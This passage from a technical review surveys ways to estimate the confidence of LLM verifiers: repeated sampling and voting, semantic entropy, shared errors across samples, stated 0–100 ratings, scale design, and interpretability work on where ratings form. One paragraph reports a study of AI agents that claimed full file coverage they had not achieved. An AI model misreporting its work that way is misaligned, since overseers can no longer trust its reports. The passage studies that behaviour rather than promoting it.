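The advantage disappears on these pairs, where GPT-5.5's written ratings, with ties broken by a coin toss, did as well as the second model and its probabilities. The workaround beats Gemini alone, which scored 74.7% with one repetition on the same set of comparisons, so the reasoning from GPT-5.5 clearly helped. There is little sign that the token probabilities added anything.

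## Confidence from repeated sampling

Repeated sampling can estimate confidence without token probabilities, because it only requires running the same prompt many times and reading the outputs. The samples can come from the generator or the verifier. If the generator solves a problem many times, the score is the share of solutions that reach the same answer. If the verifier judges one fixed solution many times, the score is the share of verdicts that agree.

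Suppose the generator solves the odd-number problem ten times and eight solutions end in 10,000. The agreement rate for that answer is 0.8. Suppose the verifier then judges the solution that checks only three cases in ten separate runs, and returns "not valid" in eight of them. The agreement rate for that verdict is also 0.8, but it supports rejecting the solution, while the first rate supports accepting the solution's answer. Researchers have studied repeated answers far more than repeated verdicts, so some of the evidence applies to verifiers only by analogy.

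### Majority voting and the agreement rate

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over reasoning traces and named it *self-consistency*. The model writes m traces, the software extracts the final answer a_i from each, and the most frequent answer wins:

chosen answer = argmax_a sum_i 1(a_i = a)

Here 1(a_i = a) is 1 if sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a problem has many wrong answers and different mistakes seldom lead to the same one, while correct traces all reach the same answer. Weighting each vote by a normalised probability gave almost the same accuracy as an unweighted count.

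If n_winner of K samples give the most common answer, that answer's agreement rate is n_winner/K. The original method needed only the answer, and other researchers later used the agreement rate as a confidence score. Voting may improve accuracy even when the agreement rate does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Semantic entropy

Counting is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. Free text first needs a rule for when two answers are the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed *semantic entropy* for this purpose, which takes three steps:

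1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. A second model, trained to detect whether one statement follows from another, compares the answers, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other. In the procedure that *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes, the software takes the answers one at a time and either adds each to an existing group or starts a new one.
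3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where n_k is the number of answers in group k:

p_k = n_k/K

H = − sum_k p_k log p_k

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it reaches log K if no two do. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this count-based entropy by log K to get a score between 0 and 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a version that weights each answer by the probability of its full text, which favours short answers.

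Suppose ten samples for the odd-number problem consist of "10,000" four times, "ten thousand" twice, "100²" twice, 5,050 once and 10,100 once. Treated as strings, they form five groups, with an entropy of 1.47 (using natural logarithms) and an agreement rate of 0.4. Grouped by meaning, they form three groups, with an entropy of 0.64 and an agreement rate of 0.8. Entropy also depends on how the minority splits. If both wrong samples had been 5,050, the agreement rate would still be 0.8, but the entropy would drop to 0.50.

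For a yes-or-no verdict, grouping samples by meaning and computing their entropy is pointless. With two possible outcomes, the agreement rate determines the entropy, so both measures rank the cases in the same order. Grouping by meaning matters when the model writes an argument instead of a verdict.

### Sampling error

If a verifier returns a given verdict with probability p each time, its share among K independent samples has a standard error of

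SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/K)

If 8 of 10 samples agree, the confidence estimate is 0.8, with a standard error of sqrt(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 0.13. The 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from 0.49 to 0.94, which just includes 0.5, the value for a coin toss. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so it falls to about 0.06 with 40 samples and 0.03 with 160.

The formula fails when all the samples agree, because it then gives an error of zero. A verifier that returns a given verdict 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of returning it ten times in a row.

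Repeated sampling measures how often the model gives a verdict, but taking more samples does not establish whether that verdict is right. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states formally that, as the number of samples grows, majority voting becomes certain to pick the correct answer only if that answer is the model's most probable one.

Suppose a model gives the right verdict with a probability of 0.6. A single verdict is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 samples about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the same majority votes are right about 25% and 2% of the time. The agreement rate approaches 0.6 in both cases as samples are added, so a user who sees only the votes can't tell which case it is.

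### Repeated verdicts on one solution

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) ran a large test of repeated verdicts. They used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to reason at length and then return 1 or 0 for a solution. They tested it on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 solutions to each problem and 64 verdicts on each solution. Voting over the verdicts raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 94.5% to 97.5%, removing just over half of the errors. On the 2025 problems, accuracy levelled off at about 96.0%. The 2025 problems are the fairer test because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the verifier to keep.

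They attribute the remaining errors to a bias in the model that more computation cannot remove. These errors also occurred on easier problems. On one problem that the generator solved 67% of the time, the verifier misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions.

Other tests measure how often a single verdict matches the majority of many verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases. Extra verdicts helped a lot at first, then less and less. The paper recommends 10 to 20 verdicts for results that need high confidence, and up to 50 for high-stakes borderline cases. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, and attributes the gain mainly to removing sampling noise.

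A strong model's verdicts on a narrow question can be much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all the files it was meant to. The verifier classified each agent's report as admitting the gap, leaving it out or claiming full coverage. It judged each run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each verdict is included in the majority it is compared with. Resampling the verdicts changed the study's overall rates by less than one percentage point, so one verdict per run is enough when only the overall rate matters.

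These agreement figures don't measure accuracy. A verifier that accepted the three-case solution every time would agree with its own majority verdict 100% of the time.

Shi and Jin also combined repeated answers with repeated verdicts. The generator writes N solutions, the verifier judges each M times, and each distinct answer a gets the score

score(a) = r(a) − α × ln(NM)/(N_a × M + 1)

where r(a) is the share of favourable verdicts on the solutions that end in a, N_a is the number of those solutions, and α sets the size of the penalty. With 16 solutions, 16 verdicts on each and α = 1, an answer that only one solution reached loses 0.33, while one that ten solutions reached loses 0.03. A rare answer therefore needs much better verdicts to win. With a generator that solved 54.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in a single attempt, this method reached 70.0% for 16 times the computation and 83.3%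 with more.

### Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

Repeated sampling can estimate a verdict's average probability over all reasoning traces, while a single token probability reflects only one trace. We can estimate this average by calculating the fraction of sampled verdicts that are "yes" or, where token probabilities are available, by averaging the final probability of "yes" across the sampled traces.

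Let q(z) be the probability of "yes" after trace z, and let μ be its average over traces. A sampled verdict, scored 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", has the variance

μ(1 − μ) = Var[q(z)] + E[q(z)(1 − q(z))]

The first term on the right comes from differences between traces, and the second from the random draw of the verdict token once a trace is finished. Using the verdict token's probability instead of sampling the token removes the second term, leaving a variance of Var[q(z)].

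Suppose the verifier writes one of two equally likely traces, and the probability of "yes" is 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other, for an average of 0.6. We can estimate this average by sampling a verdict after each trace and counting the "yes" verdicts, or by reading the probability of "yes" after each trace and averaging. A sampled verdict has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A probability reading has a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, because each reading lies 0.3 from the average. The extra 0.15 comes from sampling the verdict after the trace, and is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7. With ten traces, the standard error is 0.155 for counting and 0.095 for averaging. Counting would need about 27 traces to match the standard error of averaging ten readings.

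For the same number of traces, averaging the probability of "yes" (q) is never less precise than counting "yes" verdicts, but the gain depends on how uncertain the verdict still is at the end of each trace. If the verifier writes no trace, q is the same every time, so one reading gives the exact value. At the other extreme, suppose 60% of traces end with q at 0.99 and 40% end with it at 0.01. Averaging is then only slightly more precise, with a variance per trace of 0.230 compared with 0.240 for counting.

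In practice, traces are often close to that second extreme. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. For each sample, Bahuguna measured the gap in log-probability between the chosen letter and the most probable alternative. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4, or odds of several hundred million to one. Among samples for the same question, the gap did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The study tested answers rather than verdicts, but a verifier that reasons before giving a one-token verdict works in much the same way.

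Weighting votes by confidence does little to improve accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting schemes on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

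Averaging probabilities is therefore worth the trouble when the verifier gives its verdict directly, or after a short trace that leaves the verdict undecided. It also helps on a fine rating scale, where LLM-as-a-Verifier averages expected scores over repeated traces. After a long trace that ends in a yes or no, counting verdicts is nearly as good and works with any model. The two methods estimate the same quantity only if the software reports probabilities at the same temperature it uses for sampling. In the example, both estimates approach 0.6 as the number of traces grows, whether or not "yes" is right.

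### When the samples repeat a mistake

The main objection to agreement as a confidence score is that a model can make the same mistake every time. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about video clips, slightly below the 78.5 of a single ordinary call. On the questions it got wrong, Gemini tended to misread the scene the same way in at least two of the three runs, for example by counting one person twice across two shots.

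Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested on a larger scale whether agreement among samples indicates a correct answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond and AIME, drawing 50 samples per question and 265,000 in all. Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all 12 comparisons, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Sampling noise can't explain this error rate, because the standard error for an agreement rate of 0.8 is below 0.06 at 50 samples. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

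The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with fixed model versions and saw the same overconfidence. GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but both models were right 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. According to Althoubi's summary of the study, shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

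Separate samples from one prompt cannot influence each other, so something else must explain why they agree on a wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain it. They estimated the preference for each question from some runs, used it to simulate independent votes, and compared the result with the agreement in a held-out run. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's participants, and differences between their set-ups may account for the rest. Agreement was still somewhat informative as a confidence score, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

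Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 further samples all mean the same as the answer from greedy decoding. On two sets of factual questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

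That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The result for P(True) is more informative because this score uses no repeated samples. It also fell, from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75, so a model that repeats a mistake also tends to rate it as true when asked.

#### Reasoning and repeated errors

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes repeated errors more likely. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights, which rules out differences in size or training. His measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

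C = sum_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and n_a the number that gave the wrong answer a. If four of five wrong samples say 5,050 and one says 10,100, C is 12/20 = 0.6. The table gives the averages over questions with at least two wrong samples out of eight.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
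|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The chance rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes were wrong on different questions. On questions where both modes made at least two errors, the chance also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

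Voting was still useful. With reasoning on, the share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight cut the error rate by about a quarter for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Models make fewer errors with reasoning on, but when they do make one, their samples are more likely to all agree on the wrong answer.

#### Average gains and individual losses

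Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering expected accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna found that, compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. A loss occurs when, for example, the correct answer comes up 20% of the time and a wrong one comes up more often. A single sample then has a 20% chance of being right, and a large vote has almost none. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are small, but a stronger one need not do better. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on the same benchmark were right only 52% of the time.

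*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested much stronger models on the US law school admission test. On the 77 questions of one official test, a vote over five samples did not change GPT-5's score of 97.4%, because all five samples repeated its few errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the vote raised the score from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of about 28 wrong first answers and changing no correct answers to wrong ones. The paper calls this effect negligible, but it matters to anyone who wants the last few answers to be right.

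### The reasoning-trajectory study

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on answers that were confidently wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on about 200 questions each from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The models saw each question without its answer options and wrote five reasoning traces, which the researchers matched to the options.

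The study's new geometric score uses an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar content lie close together. The software cuts each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words and measures how close the second-to-last window is to each option. The researchers skip the last window because it often just restates the chosen answer. The score is high if the second-to-last window is much closer to one option than to the next closest. For comparison, the researchers also showed the model its own trace and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

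They sorted the questions into three groups: those where the most common answer was right, those where it was wrong but at least one trace was right, and those where no trace was right. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six pairings of model and benchmark. The middle column shows whether a score is higher for correct answers than for errors where no trace was right. The last column compares the two kinds of error, and a value below 0.5 means higher confidence in the errors where no trace was right.

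| Score | Right answers against errors with no correct trace | Errors with no correct trace against errors with one |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.48–0.61 | 0.06–0.20 |
| Entropy over answer groups | 0.48–0.61 | 0.06–0.21 |
| Geometric score | 0.61–0.88 | 0.11–0.39 |
| Verbal rating | 0.60–0.77 | 0.45–0.62 |

The vote-based scores could not separate right answers from errors where none of the sampled traces was correct. The confidence interval included 0.5 in all six pairings. The geometric score and the verbal rating still helped separate the two groups, with a signal that ranged from weak to strong.

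Both groups in the last column consist of wrong answers, so a good confidence score should be similar for both and give a value near 0.5. The verbal rating does this, but the other methods give far too much confidence when no trace was right. For the vote share, much of this results from the grouping, because the winning wrong answer can have all five votes if no trace reached the right answer, but at most four if one did.

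Matching traces to options adds some noise because it relies on short texts that another model wrote for each option. On GPQA, the most common answer was right 70% of the time when those texts were most distinct and 45% when they were most alike, so some apparent errors may be correct traces that the software matched to the wrong option.

Over all questions, not only the confidently wrong ones, the vote share from eight samples had a median AUROC of 0.71. A combined score from four traces reached 0.78. But part of that score is "coverage", for which one model proposes possible answers and another checks whether the correct one is among them. As Boubnovski Martell and colleagues describe it, that check seems to need the answer key, which a user with a new question would not have. Their comparison of the geometric margin with the vote share on the same chosen answers is a better guide to the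 practical gain. The margin's median advantage there was 0.060.

The study scored the generator's answers, so it does not directly test repeated verdicts. The same weakness should apply to verdicts if a verifier misses the same gap in a proof in every trace. Heimdall's plateau is consistent with this.

### Using a different model

If one model keeps making the same mistake, another may not share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They used this difference between models to build an error detector based on hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. A small classifier trained on the hidden states of the model that gave the answer had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 for self-consistent errors on a dataset it was not trained on. Adding a classifier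 on a second model's hidden states raised this to 0.79 to 0.88. The method requires open weights and labelled examples.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Errors coincide more easily in multiple choice because there are few wrong options and one is often tempting. Giving each model an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. Ding likewise found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

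*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the wrong majority answers that a second opinion corrects and the right ones that it makes wrong. In tests of three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, letting another model override the vote could help a weaker model, but the comparisons did not establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

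### The cost of more samples

The cost of voting grows in proportion to the number of samples. At May 2026 prices, ten reasoning traces in the study by Boubnovski Martell and colleagues cost between 1.7 and 9.1 cents per question. The embeddings for the geometric score cost about 0.003 cents, so almost all the expense comes from generating the traces.

Drawing the same number of samples for every case wastes many of them on easy cases. In the overclaiming study, checking the verifier took 5,418 extra verdicts, and 4,935 of them went to runs where all eight verdicts agreed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead keeps sampling until its estimate of semantic entropy is good enough. *Semantic Entropy Probes* avoids repeated sampling at test time by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states.

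Bahuguna tested a stopping rule that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64 samples. The rule used 63% of the full vote's samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote's. However, when the first eight samples share a mistake, the rule stops early and accepts the wrong answer with high agreement.

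## Confidence stated as a number

A verbal rating needs neither token probabilities nor repeated samples and uses only a few extra tokens, so any model that follows instructions can give one. But the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that answers rated 90 are right 90% of the time.

### How to ask

The simplest prompt asks for the verdict and the rating in one reply. For the odd-number problem, it could read:

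> Below are a problem and a proposed solution. Decide whether the solution is a complete and correct proof. Reply on two lines. On the first line, write "valid" or "not valid". On the second, write the percent chance, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that an expert marker would reach the same verdict.

The prompt needs to define the number. If it only asks for "confidence", a reply of "not valid" and 5 could mean a 5% chance that the solution is valid or a 5% chance that the verdict is right. If the number is defined as the chance that the verdict is right, a consistent verifier never goes below 50, because at 40 the opposite verdict would be more likely to be right. With four options, the minimum is 25. The format of the number also matters. In pilot runs for *Beyond 0–100*, a study of rating scales, Dai and Wang (2026) found that about 8% of replies contained a range such as "85–90" or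 a fraction when the prompt did not require a whole number.

The rating can also come from a second prompt that contains the finished answer and asks only how likely it is to be right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used ten verbal classes for this, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and got a usable score, with an AUROC of 0.71. A similar ten-class scale failed when Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used it in a single prompt. Five of seven models answered fewer than 5% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 59–76% when the prompt asked for confidence as a percentage. The prompt told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" before there was any answer, so they may have written a class in place of the answer.

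A third format asks the model for several guesses, each with a probability. For the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, the model might give 10,000 at 85%, 5,050 at 10% and 10,100 at 5%. The software takes the first guess as the answer and 0.85 as its score. This format makes the model list alternative answers, whose probabilities should total no more than 100%. It adds nothing for a yes-or-no verdict, because the second probability is simply 100% minus the first.

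Ratings from separate samples can add up to more than 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, sampled several answers to each question and added up the mean ratings of the distinct answers. The totals often exceeded 1, which means a model gave high ratings to answers that contradicted each other.

Finally, the software can average several ratings of one answer. Damani and colleagues kept the answer fixed, sampled several written analyses of it and averaged the resulting ratings. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the ratings of any one answer varied little. Averaging reduces the noise between samples, but if every rating is too high, the average will be too high as well.

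### Early results

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words and numbers, using its measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for models trained on human feedback, stated ratings were better calibrated than token probabilities. In a 2024 paper, Xiong and colleagues tested a range of prompts and found that the ratings were usually too high. Damani and colleagues summarise all three results in their review of earlier work.

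Later studies have narrowed these findings without overturning them. Tian compared the ratings with token probabilities that human-feedback training can distort, so the ratings could do better and still be inaccurate. The overconfidence Xiong found now varies widely from one model to the next. Researchers have also begun to test the 0-to-100 scale and the assumption that the number reflects something inside the model, both of which the early work mostly took for granted.

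### Overconfidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a percentage on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and always writing 25 would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, so its users would have been better off replacing every rating with 50, which scores 0.25. Nearly all its ratings were close to 25 or between 80 and 100. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was slightly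 underconfident on all four types of question.

A Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the ranking doesn't measure only honesty about uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. It scored better than the roughly 0.143 it would have received for writing 83 on every question, so its ratings contained information about which answers were wrong. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, where a constant rating would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's ratings therefore separated right from wrong answers better than Gemini's. Part of this separation is easy on this test, since a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design and a rating near 25 is the obvious response to them.

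### Round numbers and the choice of scale

The second recurring fault is that models use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang tested six models on multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), with greedy decoding. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions and answered 85% of those correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% and answered 79% of those correctly.

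Clustering and overconfidence are different faults. A verifier that gave only ratings of 60 and 90 could be perfectly calibrated. But ratings can't rank verdicts that share the same value, so if half of all verdicts have the lowest rating, a user can't use the ratings to pick out the least certain 10% for human review.

Dai and Wang changed how fine the scale was (0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100), raised the bottom (20–100, 40–100 and 60–100), and tried irregular ranges (0–73, 14–86, 7–79, 3–38 and 0–97). They always told the model that the bottom meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty. Before computing the scores, they rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1.

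The 0–20 scale came out best on both of the measures below.

| Model | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

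The M-ratio comes from psychology, where it compares how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the person can do the task. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information. Dai and Wang compute both halves of the ratio from the ratings, at different cut-offs, so a value of 1 doesn't have such a clear meaning in their version.

A more serious problem is that Dai and Wang's discrimination figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B are too high for the ratings they describe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was wrong on 21% of those, or 14.4% of all questions. It was wrong on 22% of the questions overall, so about 65% of its wrong answers had the highest possible rating. A right answer can tie with these but cannot rank above them. Even if every other pair were in the correct order, the AUROC could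 not be much above 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79.

The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the M-ratios. The calibration gain is more believable, but a scale that only lowered the ratings slightly would also produce it, because all six models were overconfident at the value they gave most often. The clustering result comes from simply counting the ratings, and other studies report the same thing.

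Changing the range of the scale didn't get rid of the round numbers. With a range of 0–73, 14–86 or 7–79, between 69% and 83% of ratings were still multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are. On the 3–38 scale, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings bunched even more tightly near the top. Sampling at temperature 1 helped only slightly, as 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the standard scale were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute the round numbers to how often they appear in training text, which seems likely, but they did not examine any training data.

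### What the number reflects

If the numbers a model writes are largely habitual, the rating might have little to do with the answer. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the origin of the rating inside Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with about 62 layers of computation. An *activation* is the hidden state at a given token and layer. Information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones.

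Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt containing a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a line break, the instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The line break comes before the instructions, so the activation there cannot depend on the request for a rating. They used this to test whether the model computes its confidence at the colon, from the question and answer, or has already computed it by the line break and retrieves it later.

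#### Changing the activations

In the first experiment, *steering*, the researchers found the direction in which activations differ between high- and low-confidence cases, then shifted the activation at one position along that direction. Shifting it at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or the token just before the answer.

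They then replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, which made the rating drop to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone, in a single layer, brought back part of the rating. This step, called *activation patching*, shows that the line break holds enough information to influence the rating even when the answer's own activations have been replaced. Replacing only the line break's activation with an average partly disrupted the rating.

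The activation at the line break might still describe the answer rather than assess it. To test this, the researchers moved the activation from one question to another. A low-confidence activation lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, which is hard to explain if the activation only describes the answer.

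#### Blocking the flow of information

The last set of interventions cut the links between positions. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the line break to the colon changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control. Cutting the links from the question and answer to the colon had no more effect than the control. Cutting the link from the answer to the line break changed the first token in about 20% of cases, and this effect came earlier, at layers 22 to 28. This order is consistent with information passing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

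With the longer ten-class prompt, cutting the link between colon and line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information can instead pass through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. That is plausible, but it means the direct read-out shows up only with the short prompt. Even with that prompt, cutting the link left most ratings intact, so the direct route is one of several, as the researchers acknowledge.

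#### More than token probabilities, but not better

The researchers also trained simple linear models to predict the rating. Six measures derived from the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. (A separate comparison of positions gives an R² of about 0.75 at the line break and 0.2 just before the answer.) The rating therefore reflects more than the probability of the answer's words.

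The rating was still a slightly worse confidence score than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the rating. Whatever the rating reflects beyond token probability did not help find errors on these questions.

The main pattern also held for Gemma on mathematics and MMLU questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping again pointed to the line break, but disrupting that position alone had no visible effect because the reasoning trace held the same information in many places. Kumaran and colleagues did not test the models on answers written by other models. A verifier probably forms its rating of another model's short answer in a similar way, because the activation at the line break depends only on the text before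 it, whoever wrote it.

#### Models whose ratings say almost nothing

Smaller models can write nearly the same rating every time. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. Two models never gave a rating below 50 in more than 500 answers. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68 and came almost entirely from the few ratings below the ceiling.

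Cacioli classifies all seven sets of ratings as invalid under a rule he fixed before collecting the data. The rule depends mainly on whether ratings fall above or below 50, so it ignores any difference between 85 and 100. The ratings did carry some information. Their mean across the seven models had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty, although Cacioli presents this as information that the models have but fail to express.

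Results from Gemma 3 4B are better evidence of a gap between the confidence information inside a model and the ratings it writes. Cacioli (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.554 for the model's written ratings, 97.7% of which were at the maximum, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The entropy of the first token's probabilities reached 0.701 on the same questions, and classifiers trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and position.

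Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B belong to the same family, but the difference in their results can't be attributed to size alone because the prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a confidence class in a second prompt, while Cacioli asked for a percentage in the same reply, and no one has run both prompts on both models. Whatever the cause, the two results are compatible, because a model can compute an assessment of its answer and then lose most of that information when turning it into a number.

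Two other studies look at where the loss occurs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction in a model's activations that tracks accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that controls the stated rating, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Adjusting the rating to match the accuracy signal improved calibration. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated ratings in two models to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Intervening on those components also improved calibration. Both methods require open weights.

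### Training models to give better ratings

If the information is already in the model, training might teach it to write a more useful number. Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the share of correct answers set the target rating, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to write an answer followed by that rating.

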